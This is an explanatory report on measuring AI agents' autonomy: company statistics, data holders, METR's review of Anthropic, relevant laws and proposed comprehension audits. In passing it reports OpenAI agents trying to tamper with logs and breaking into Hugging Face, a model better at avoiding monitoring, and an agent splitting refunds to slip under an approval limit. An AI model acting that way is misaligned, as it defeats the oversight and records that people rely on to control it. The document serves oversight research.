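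People therefore see about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. That may be enough if the automated checks rank them well, since reading more might only turn up false alarms. But most transcripts that count as "monitored" at Anthropic are never seen by a person, and the 100% figure covers only monitoring.

The share of blocked actions is even harder to interpret. It could be tiny because the agents rarely attempt dangerous actions or because the monitor rarely catches them. One in 47,000 is more than 21,000 blocked actions in the month. If every block was correct, the monitor missed about 2,300 dangerous actions if it catches 90% of them, and about 190,000 if it catches 10%. The published share would be the same in both cases, so a company would have to measure the detection rate by having agents attempt known bad behaviour and counting how often the monitor caught it. Chan and colleagues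 include this among their metrics. Park also lists detection rates for known misbehaviour among the things outsiders would need, along with independent attempts to defeat the monitoring.

According to Anthropic's figures for one week in July, safety research used 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, and 12% of the portion for AI-led work. The higher share in AI-led work is slightly reassuring because it suggests that AI isn't speeding up only capabilities work. But one week is a small sample, and safety research often needs less computing power than training a leading model, so these percentages don't measure its share of effort.

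### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own figures that autumn. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without help. For tasks that staff gave to agents and that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Epoch AI puts monitoring runs and keeping released models available in the same category, so the difference supports its decision to divide the work finely.

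The 46% success rate is closer to a measure of capability than of delegation. It leaves out every task that researchers kept for themselves, and it would rise if they became better at choosing tasks that agents can finish. A researcher who delegated only one safe task a month could have a success rate of 100%. OpenAI's spending figure is more useful for measuring delegation. The company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, although this doesn't show how closely anyone supervised the work.

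Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). It also found no significant acceleration in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The remaining 12% or so are the changes relevant to measuring how much autonomy AI is given, but they may be the least important ones, because a count of changes gives a corrected typo the same weight as a new training method.

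| Company and period | Share with more AI autonomy | What the company counts | What AI must do | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% | AI research and development work | Do most of a task while a person supervises and approves | How much each task matters |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 46% | Tasks of two to four human hours that staff hand to agents | Finish without help | Work that staff don't hand over |
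| Google DeepMind, October 2026 | About 12% | Code changes | Manage without a person steering or contributing | Research that isn't code |

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to fix a program that scores experiments, a job that would take a person three hours. The agent does nearly all of it, and the researcher corrects the agent once and then approves the result. If most work of this type goes the same way, Anthropic's method would probably rate it as led by AI, which would raise Anthropic's figure. The same job would lower OpenAI's figure, because the agent didn't complete it unaided, and Google DeepMind's, because the code change would be among the 88% that needed a person.

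Ranking the three percentages is therefore meaningless. Google DeepMind's 12% could even represent more autonomy than Anthropic's 26%, since a change that needs no steering is nearer to level 5, where Anthropic found nothing. Each company's figure can still be compared with its own earlier ones if the method stays the same. OpenAI's figure doubled in seven months, and Anthropic's rose at least 26-fold in six. But Anthropic's figure started from almost nothing and depends on a threshold, so its faster rise doesn't show that Anthropic is handing over its research faster.

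## The data such tracking needs and who holds it

To check the figures that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published, an outsider would need records that only those companies hold. For agents at other organisations, the records are split among several parties, and often nobody has combined them.

Suppose an electricity supplier uses an agent to answer billing complaints. The supplier bought it from a software vendor, which built it on a developer's model and runs it on rented cloud servers. The agent refunds a customer $900 instead of $90. The supplier requires approval only for refunds above $1,000, so nobody reviews this one. Two days later a clerk notices the error and recovers the money.

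The model relies on the vendor's software to move money. It receives text from that software and replies with more text, in this case a request to run the refund tool with the amount filled in. The vendor's software then controls whether the tool runs. The model provider, the company that runs the model and sends its replies to the vendor's software, therefore knows what the request contained but may never learn whether the refund went through.

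| Party | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The agent's instructions, the complaint, and the model's request for a $900 refund | Whether the payment system was live or a test copy; the clerk's correction |
| Maker of the agent product | The whole session, the $1,000 limit, and any approvals | Corrections that staff make in other software |
| Deploying organisation | Permissions, the payment, the clerk's review, and the recovered money | Whether agents at other firms make the same error; often the model's full reasoning |
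| Cloud host | Which account used which servers, when, and which outside services they contacted | What the traffic meant, and usually whether an agent or an ordinary program sent it |

The supplier has the best view, but its records are in at least three places: the agent's log, the payment system and the accounting software. Unless the entries share a reference number, an investigator would have to match them by date and amount. The provider and the vendor, however, serve many customers. If the same model misplaces decimal points at forty suppliers, each supplier sees a few odd refunds, and only the provider or the vendor can see the pattern.

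Contracts can change who holds which data. A vendor whose customers install the product on their own servers may receive no logs. If a customer uses the model through a cloud company's service, the cloud company may hold the requests that would otherwise go to the developer.

### Why a provider sees separate requests

The vendor's software reaches the model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The model typically keeps no memory between requests, so the software sends the relevant history again each time. A job with 30 steps may reach the provider as 30 requests, each with a slightly longer history than the last.

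Linking these requests can be difficult because the software may summarise the history to save money, pass part of the job to a helper agent with fresh instructions, or send some steps to another company's model. Thousands of agents may also share one customer account. Anthropic ran into this problem in its February study and has called for research across the industry on how to link requests while protecting privacy.

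A session number would solve part of the problem. If the vendor attached the same random number to every request in a job, the provider could count how many steps the agent took between messages from a person. But the provider would depend on the vendor to do this correctly. The provider would also get a more detailed picture of the vendor's business, which the vendor may not want to give to a company that sells competing products.

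Even a complete session record ends with the last request to the model. If a clerk later corrects an agent's refund in the accounting software, without contacting the model, the provider can't distinguish that refund from one that nobody checked.

### Models that leave no provider record

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run the models. If the supplier ran such a model on its own servers, its requests to the model would stay on those servers. The developer might know how many people had downloaded the file, but not what any of them did with it. If the supplier rented servers instead, the host would see little beyond heavy use of AI chips.

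A tracking system built on providers' data would miss agents that run on privately hosted models. It could also lead to more of them. If providers began reporting on their customers' agents, deployers with strict confidentiality rules, or with something to hide, would have a reason to switch to models they could run privately. Measured autonomy might then fall while actual autonomy rose.

### The minimum record

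To judge how much autonomy a deployer grants and what comes of it, an outside assessor would need at least six kinds of record.

| Record | What it should show | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | What the agent could do, including access that someone gave it by mistake | Deployer |
| Approval settings | Which actions needed a person's consent, and when anyone changed this | Deployer or vendor |
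| Actions taken | Each consequential tool call, its time, the model version, and whether the system was live | Deployer or vendor |
| Reviews | What a person checked, when, and for how long | Deployer |
| Reversals | What someone undid, who noticed the problem, and how long it took | Deployer |
| Incidents | Harm, near misses, and attempts to get around restrictions | Deployer; the provider only if someone tells it |

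The records are much less useful separately. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 refunds in a month. Staff review a random 1,000 of them and reverse 20. Of the other 9,000, the supplier reverses nine after complaints. An assessor who had only the reversals would calculate an error rate of 0.29% (29 in 10,000). But the error rate among the reviewed refunds was 2%. At that rate, about 180 of the unreviewed refunds were wrong and about 171 are still uncorrected, perhaps because customers seldom complain about getting too much money.

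Deployers hold nearly all of this information, but most published measurements come from providers and developers, partly for convenience. A handful of companies run the leading models, and each can study millions of conversations at once, whereas an assessor would have to approach deployers one at a time.

### Summaries, identifiers and logs

The least risky way to share data is the kind of privacy-preserving summary behind Anthropic's usage studies. Anthropic covered coding sessions from about 235,000 people this way. The risk to privacy is fairly low, although a model still analyses conversations that users may have thought private. Customers' trade secrets are also fairly safe because Anthropic leaves out the smallest groups, but this also hides rare uses. Summaries don't help anyone reconstruct a particular incident.

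Agent identifiers and activity logs would help with that. Much of the discussion of them goes back to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which assessed identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier shows others that they are dealing with an AI agent, and which one. It can also link to details such as the underlying model and who is responsible for the agent. In the refund example, the payment company currently sees an instruction from the supplier's account. With an identifier, it would know that an agent had sent the instruction, and could set a lower limit for agents than for staff.

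Identifiers also partly solve the problem of openly released models. The 2024 paper suggests that cloud hosts and the companies whose services agents use could help make privately run agents visible. A payment company, for example, can ask for an identifier wherever the model runs. This works less well if the agent logs in with an employee's password and uses an ordinary web browser, because it then looks like the employee.

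Monitoring could stop a bad refund as it happens, while a log lets an investigator work out afterwards what the agent read, what it did, and whether anyone approved it. But the billing agent's log would contain sensitive information, including customers' names, addresses and payment histories. It would also contain the vendor's instructions to the agent, which competitors would like to read, and details of internal systems that would help an attacker. A central store of many companies' logs would be a tempting target and would give its owner great power, a danger the 2024 paper also raises.

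Deployers could avoid much of this burden by keeping their own logs and giving an outside body only a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's entries. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the entries, so an investigator could later check that the log was intact without the outside body having read it. This would help detect tampering by agents like the ones at OpenAI that tried to tamper with logs, but it wouldn't reveal events the deployer never recorded.

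### Confidential reports and industry totals

Chan and colleagues, whose 14 metrics cover automation inside AI companies, recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals. They name four metrics as promising candidates for this reporting: the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI subverts research, how a company divides its computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to computing.

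Reports of this kind pose little risk to individuals' privacy, since they consist mostly of figures about companies. The risk to trade secrets is larger. Someone who knows how a company divides its computing power can infer a lot about its plans, and a government office holding these figures from every leading developer would attract spies. Publishing only the combined total protects companies less when few of them contribute. If only two report, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's.

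Totals also don't show which companies have the most incidents. Twenty incidents among five developers could mean four at each or all twenty at one, and the second case is much more alarming. A government that received the individual reports could tell the difference even if it published only the total, but the public would then depend on the government to act.

In its comment on the US government's AI action plan, METR asked the government to measure research automation and reliance on AI, both at leading AI developers and in "other critical industries". It also asked the government to prepare reporting rules for deployments above a certain scale. Such rules might apply to the electricity supplier, which Chan and colleagues' metrics would not cover.

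### Auditors inside companies

Some evidence is too sensitive to publish and too complicated to reduce to a few numbers. One solution is to let outside evaluators examine it. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It explained that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this information and publish their evidence and conclusions about the risks.

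The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff can use Anthropic's tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk-assessment team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. These terms are better than those Jurkovic and colleagues had for their October review, which Anthropic could have vetoed. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. In the same report, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

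Embedded auditors have drawbacks too. Each additional person who can read unreleased results might leak them or have a laptop stolen, and staff may write less frankly if outsiders can read their messages. Companies also compete to hire the few people who can do this work.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. The level matters for records of autonomy because a company can tighten its approval settings during an audit and loosen them afterwards, which an auditor at the lowest level could easily miss.

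### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the best test so far of what an outsider can learn from inside a company. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's own list, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes metrics from two stages of training, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model.

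This access was unusually deep but had limits. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR worked from records and interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team wasn't unanimous, and said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. The public part of the evidence is a composite of many benchmarks, on which scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

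METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, this means that without AI's help, Anthropic would still be working about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

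Access to internal data clearly improved the answer. According to Mowshowitz, the scores of internal models rule out the explanation that Anthropic made one large jump and then carried on at its old pace, which someone who looked only at released models could still argue. He also says recent internal releases raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, a date that only an insider could supply for a model the company never released.

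Most of what METR learned about the causes stayed private. METR writes in its redaction summary that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative. A table in the assessment lists what METR saw but couldn't describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

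Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The concern is serious, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk that METR was studying. But Anthropic alone decided what to remove, and it also has commercial reasons for secrecy, so readers can't tell which redactions served which purpose.

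The loss is greater because much of the hidden evidence was ambiguous. METR says the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. A trusted summary might have been enough if the evidence had pointed clearly in one direction. But another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same data, and nobody outside can examine it. METR thinks readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

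Comparing Anthropic's public and private risk reports gives an idea of how much editing can change. The public version, from August, described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. Both versions are defensible, but a reader of the public one would probably have guessed a lower number.

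Nor could METR check everything it had planned to. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a check on how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Chan and colleagues would have companies report this division, among other figures, confidentially to governments. An evaluator who works by invitation can do little when a company withdraws an item, but a government with legal powers could insist on it. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

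METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it used Anthropic's models for free in the analysis. It also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Its candour about these problems is reassuring, but every evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill will have the same incentive to soften its criticism.

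The assessment was also mostly about speed. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training with full autonomy, although researchers described "signs of life". But the data METR lists as received includes no records of permissions, reviews or reversals. An assessor who wanted to know whether people at Anthropic check what its agents do would need different records. METR's separate tests of agent monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic come closer to addressing that question.

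### What the public gets to know

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review non-public evidence for its first Frontier Risk Report. METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then choose which non-public evidence to release, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. This approach lets METR look for risks common to several developers, but if the public version contains little about a company, readers can't tell whether the company had little to report or approved little for release.

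METR has proposed that companies tell the public more about the loss-of-control risks that arise while they develop their most advanced models. Under its disclosure framework, as summarised in PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, developers would share more about training and about the capabilities of internal models, including unreleased ones. Information too sensitive to publish could go to government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. METR acknowledges that disclosure can leak competitive information and discourage developers from looking for risks they would then have to report.

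A company that must publish every case in which an agent got around a restriction could report fewer cases by monitoring less. Any reporting rule would therefore also need to cover how thoroughly the company monitored its agents, for example how many of their actions it checked and how often the monitoring caught misbehaviour planted to test it.

Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that enthusiasm for auditing is premature. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. On this view, evidence has to be made public first so that researchers can argue about what would count as safe.

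This is a strong objection to audits of a company's overall safety. It applies much less to audits of granted autonomy, where many of the claims are simple. An auditor can check the settings and run a test to see whether the billing agent could issue a $900 refund without approval. Cotra's objection still applies to the question of whether the arrangement is safe enough.

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* accepts that transparency sometimes conflicts with security, and recommends that developers disclose their policies on internal use rather than everything about their models. It also recommends much stronger protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers can report, without being asked, that a developer isn't following its policy, but they usually do so after something has gone wrong.

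### What the law already requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring records from deployers. Systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, must be able to record events automatically. Article 26 requires deployers of these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and report serious incidents. Article 14 requires a design that lets those people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it.

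These duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Once they apply, a deployer will have to keep its logs, but won't have to publish them or count how often its staff overruled the system. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, so the rules on logs won't cover much of the delegation inside AI companies.

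California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework that covers, among other things, catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The public doesn't receive these summaries.

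Developers in California must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, covering a loss of control that causes death or injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to subvert controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so a similar event would probably count only if it met the test for deception. From 2027, the state office will publish an annual report with anonymised totals, similar to the industry-wide figures that Chan and colleagues suggest. The law doesn't require an outside audit.

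New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time and will also require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), this is the first such requirement in a US state.

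The state laws apply to developers, and the European duties on logs apply to deployers only for high-risk uses. The electricity supplier's billing agent would probably fall under neither. The supplier could raise the approval limit from $1,000 to $10,000, and none of these laws would require it to tell anyone.

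## Whether the measures can support a decision

Suppose a new law did cover the electricity supplier and required a person to approve every refund. The supplier could comply by hiring a clerk who clicks "approve" on each request without reading the complaint. The $900 refund would go out as before, but a count of human checkpoints would show an improvement.

The same problem exists inside AI companies, where the work is much harder to understand than a refund. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. That is slightly too strong, since even an empty approval slows the agent down and puts someone's name on the decision, but it won't catch an error. In 2024, a group of scientists called for a rule that AI may not improve itself without explicit human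 approval. Such a rule would do little if the people approving the work no longer understood it.

### Evidence that people have stopped reading

Some researchers say they have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who writes that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore" and that colleagues increasingly depend on the models even to find out what is going on. Another OpenAI researcher, who uses the pseudonym roon, says staff have no real choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another copy produced, and estimates that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code at Anthropic, describes a way of working in which people step in only when something is flagged. He says the company is pushing towards a next step with hundreds or thousands of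 agents, most of them started by Claude.

These are a few people's remarks, and Selsam's comes from a personal statement about AI risk, so it may not be typical. Bodkin and colleagues therefore looked in public code for a broader sign that people are paying less attention. They studied 2,135 repositories (shared stores of code) belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI, and compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. For each pull request (a proposed set of changes to the code), they recorded whether a person other than the author reviewed it and how many comments reviewers left on specific lines.

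The median regular contributor submitted about 6,300 lines of code in the first quarter of 2024 and 17,700 in the second quarter of 2026. People reviewed roughly 80% of the pull requests that didn't show signs of AI use, about the same share as before. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did, but this gap disappears if the analysis gives more weight to repositories with more contributors.

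Comments per thousand lines fell much further, to 46% of the early 2024 rate for work without detected AI and 36% for work with it. Bodkin and colleagues take this as a sign of reduced attention. Comments per pull request, which can be calculated from their monthly counts, fell less.

| Reviewed pull requests | Average lines changed | Comments per 1,000 lines | Comments per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
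| January to March 2024 | 366 | 3.96 | 1.45 |
| June 2026, no AI detected | 603 | 1.82 | 1.10 |
| June 2026, AI detected | 772 | 1.44 | 1.11 |

Reviewers made about a quarter fewer comments on each pull request. Most of the fall in comments per line comes from pull requests getting longer. The line counts also include automatically generated files, which reviewers might reasonably skip. In June, reviewers commented as often on the average AI-assisted pull request as on the others.

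The least reviewed work came from 42 accounts that had each added at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, a volume that usually indicates automation. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and about 20% in June 2026. But in repositories that were active throughout the study, people reviewed 44% in June 2026, so newer projects account for much of the drop.

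This is fair evidence that people examine each line less closely than they used to, but weak evidence about how well they understand the code, because a reviewer can understand a change and have nothing to say about it. Leading AI companies may also differ from open-source projects in either direction. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that neither a steady nor a falling review rate proves whether people understand the code, so they propose asking people directly.

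### How a comprehension audit works

In a comprehension audit, the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to independent auditors without help from AI. The auditors grade the team's understanding, not the quality of the work. Bodkin and colleagues describe the process in detail.

Auditors first learn the company's systems, as a new technical employee would, and then follow its projects, releases and code. From these they select "contributions", which are units of work that someone is accountable for and that change the company's products or beliefs. A contribution might be a new training method or a finished experiment, and it might contain the output of hundreds of agents. Auditors choose some contributions at random and others because they are important or show warning signs, such as a team's output tripling while its review comments dwindle.

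The auditors prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to learn what they should already know. The meeting resembles an oral exam and lasts perhaps ninety minutes. Contributors may use software, including AI, to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers. They must say if they learned something only after finishing the work.

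Each important aspect needs at least one contributor who can answer questions about it, but no single person has to know everything. The team needs to thoroughly understand the design, the process it followed, and how the software behaves, and to know the findings and analysis well. It does not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can do this reliably.

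The three grades are pass, conditional pass and failure. A pass can include minor gaps. A conditional pass sets a deadline for fixing a weakness in a less critical area. One critical gap, or a pattern of poor understanding in an important area, results in failure. The company must then pause work on the contribution and any release that depends on it, including internal use, until the auditors verify that the team has fixed the problem. An appeal doesn't lift the pause. A team that misses the meeting deadline faces the same restrictions until the meeting happens. After repeated failures, a unit loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases.

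Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases, which they drafted with Claude. In one, a team has built software that tests many versions of a model and automatically passes the best one to other teams. The team leader explains the design well and says the software leaves out any test run that stops early. But a colleague looks up the code and finds that it fills in the missing scores with the median from the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore beat a finished one, and nobody present knows whether this has happened. The team fails, although people had reviewed all of its pull requests.

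In the other case, an engineer reran a test after an odd result and reported only the second run. The engineer can't justify discarding the first result, and logged the problem as unresolved but never entered it in the bug-tracking system. The team still passes, because the engineer understands what was done and what remains unexplained. Grading only understanding gives people less reason to hide mistakes, but it also lets a company pass every audit while producing careless research.

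### What 22 audits can show

No company has tried comprehension audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot in which failures would have no binding consequences, and they work out how large it would have to be. If a fraction f of contributions would fail, and the auditors choose n of them at random, then:

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 10% of contributions would fail an audit, the pilot needs 22 audits to have at least a 90% chance of finding a failure. Each audit has a 90% chance of passing, so the chance that all of them pass is 0.9^21, or 10.9%, for 21 audits and 9.8% for 22. The pilot would need 45 audits if the failure rate were 5%, and nine if it were 25%.

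The audits would take a modest amount of staff time. Two auditors would need about two weeks to learn the company's systems and 11 weeks to do two audits a week, or roughly 1,000 hours between them. If four employees attend each ninety-minute meeting, the meetings would take 132 hours of employees' time. The company's total would be perhaps 150 hours, not counting the work of giving the auditors access.

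The 90% chance of finding a failure assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they miss three in ten, the chance falls to about 80% with 22 audits, and the pilot would need 32 to bring it back to 90%. A clean result also wouldn't show that the failure rate is low, because a company where 12% of contributions would fail still has about a 6% chance of passing all 22 audits. Finding one failure in 22 audits would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to more than 20%.

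So a pilot of this size could reveal a widespread loss of understanding but couldn't track a gradual one. Bodkin and colleagues accept that finding no gaps could mean either that the staff understand their work or that the audit isn't working. They would therefore also count minor gaps, which should be more common than failures, and have auditors grade separately to see whether they agree at least 90% of the time.

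### Objections to the audits

A team might cram for the meeting. Short notice makes this difficult, and auditors can ask follow-up questions or look for records from the time of the work. But an AI tutor could probably teach a capable engineer a good deal about a system in two days. The auditors would then have to judge when the engineer learned about the system, which is much harder than judging whether the engineer understands it.

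The audits could also turn engineers into scapegoats for a pace of work that their managers set. Bodkin and colleagues reply that responsibility is collective, that failures must not affect anyone's performance review, and that the company has to fix the problem. These protections would help, but an engineer whose wrong answer holds up a release will still feel the consequences. Some pressure is also intended, because Bodkin and colleagues expect people to check AI's work more carefully if they might have to explain it. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did more checking.

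Auditors may be lenient with a company that pays them or controls their access, and competition may tempt companies to weaken the standard. The proposed remedies are an independent review board, a ban on conflicts of interest and, eventually, a legal requirement that companies not choose their own auditors. These are sensible, but they depend on governments acting and on expert auditors, of whom there are very few.

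The most important long-term objection is that human understanding may stop being necessary. If AI reviewers catch more errors than people do, insisting that people understand everything would slow research without making it safer. Bodkin and colleagues answer that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate, and that people should stay in charge until someone makes a strong case that it is. That burden of proof is reasonable, but nobody has shown that human understanding is adequate either, and the audits wouldn't test whether it is. A company could test this by planting defects in its code and comparing how many human and AI reviewers find.

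### Whether to require approval

One response to empty approvals is to require better ones, and another is to require fewer. Anthropic argues for fewer in its February study of Claude users. It says that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that it is too early for rules to prescribe particular ways of working with agents. It argues that rules should focus on whether people are in a position to monitor the agent effectively and intervene.

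Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells an agent that customers find more useful when it stops less often. The argument is still good, because a stream of trivial requests can make an important one harder to spot. Anthropic's evidence that monitoring works better is weaker. Experienced users interrupt more often, but this doesn't show that they interrupt at the right moments. The finding also may not apply to work other than software.

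Anthropic doesn't say how an assessor would check whether people can monitor and intervene. One necessary condition is about timing:

time to notice + time to stop the agent < time until the harm is irreversible

If a firm's agent miscalculates customers' bills at 2 a.m. and the system sends them at 6, someone has four hours to act. An engineer who reads the log at 8 is too late, but an alert that wakes the engineer at 2:20 leaves plenty of time, provided the engineer can work out what is wrong. An assessor could test this by planting a harmless error one night, and would learn more from the result than from a year of approval records.

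When an action takes effect at once and can't be undone, there is no time to intervene, so only approval beforehand can prevent a mistake. These actions seem to be rare. About 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, so a rule covering only those would require about eight approvals per thousand calls. People would be more likely to read eight requests than a thousand, but a person or software would first have to identify the eight correctly.

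Anthropic's position is closer to that of Bodkin and colleagues than it first seems, because a comprehension audit doesn't require anyone to approve individual actions, and a person who doesn't understand an agent's work can't monitor it effectively. They disagree about what a company has to prove. Good alerts and a working stop button might be enough to pass Anthropic's test, but Bodkin and colleagues want staff to show that they would know when to press the button.

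Monitoring may also become harder. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra outperforms its predecessors but is also better at avoiding monitoring. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. A company that passes Anthropic's test with one model would therefore have to repeat it with the next.

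### How measures can be gamed

Few decisions depend on today's figures for how much autonomy AI agents are given, so companies have little reason to distort them. They would have more reason to if a high figure could halt a release.

A deployer can raise its approval rate by splitting work into more steps. Suppose each of an agent's jobs has one consequential step that nobody approves. If the deployer has a person approve nine trivial steps in each job, the log will show a 90% approval rate. Splitting can also defeat a limit. The electricity supplier's agent needs approval for refunds above $1,000, but five refunds of $800 would go through without it. An agent trying to finish its work may split refunds this way without anyone intending it. An assessor can reduce the problem by counting whole jobs, or total money moved, instead of steps. Bodkin and colleagues similarly define a contribution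 by its purpose and effect, not its size.

Passing reviews to another AI is harder to detect, because the log still shows a review for each change and a person may still approve the change after reading the AI's summary. An AI reviewer may find errors that a tired person would miss. But two copies of one model may miss the same errors, so the number of reviews doesn't show how many independent checks took place. A useful record would identify who or what read each change.

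A company could also relabel autonomous work as assisted. On Epoch AI's scale, whether AI leads the work or collaborates on it depends largely on who makes the decisions. A researcher who accepts an agent's plan with one click could honestly call it a human decision. Even the simplest label, whether AI wrote a piece of code, is easy to lose. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by mid-2026, but they call this a minimum. Some tools leave no trace by default, and a common way of tidying up code history erases the traces that others leave, so a company might only have to change a setting to lower its figure.

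Random audits make misleading records riskier for the company, because an auditor who asks how the work was done may hear an account that differs from the log, but they don't remove the incentive to mislead. Assessors should rely less on the company's own records when the stakes of a number are higher.

### Choosing a threshold

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much of their research AI does. According to Bodkin and colleagues, neither company had proposed a value that would trigger a limit as of October. Anthropic could report next year that Claude leads 60% of its research, up from 26%, without breaking any commitment based on that number.

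It's difficult to say what the limit should be. A 50% limit would allow a company at 49% whose staff understood almost nothing, but not one at 55% with excellent review. In a survey of 25 AI researchers by Field, Douglas and Krueger, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, more than half ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but they had similar doubts about drawing red lines for it. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the real risk.

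Comprehension audits partly avoid this problem because a failed audit is a reason to stop at any level of automation. But someone still has to decide how many audits a unit may fail before it loses its authority to release. Bodkin and colleagues leave such details to each company's safety framework, so a company could adopt the audits and set a limit it would never reach.

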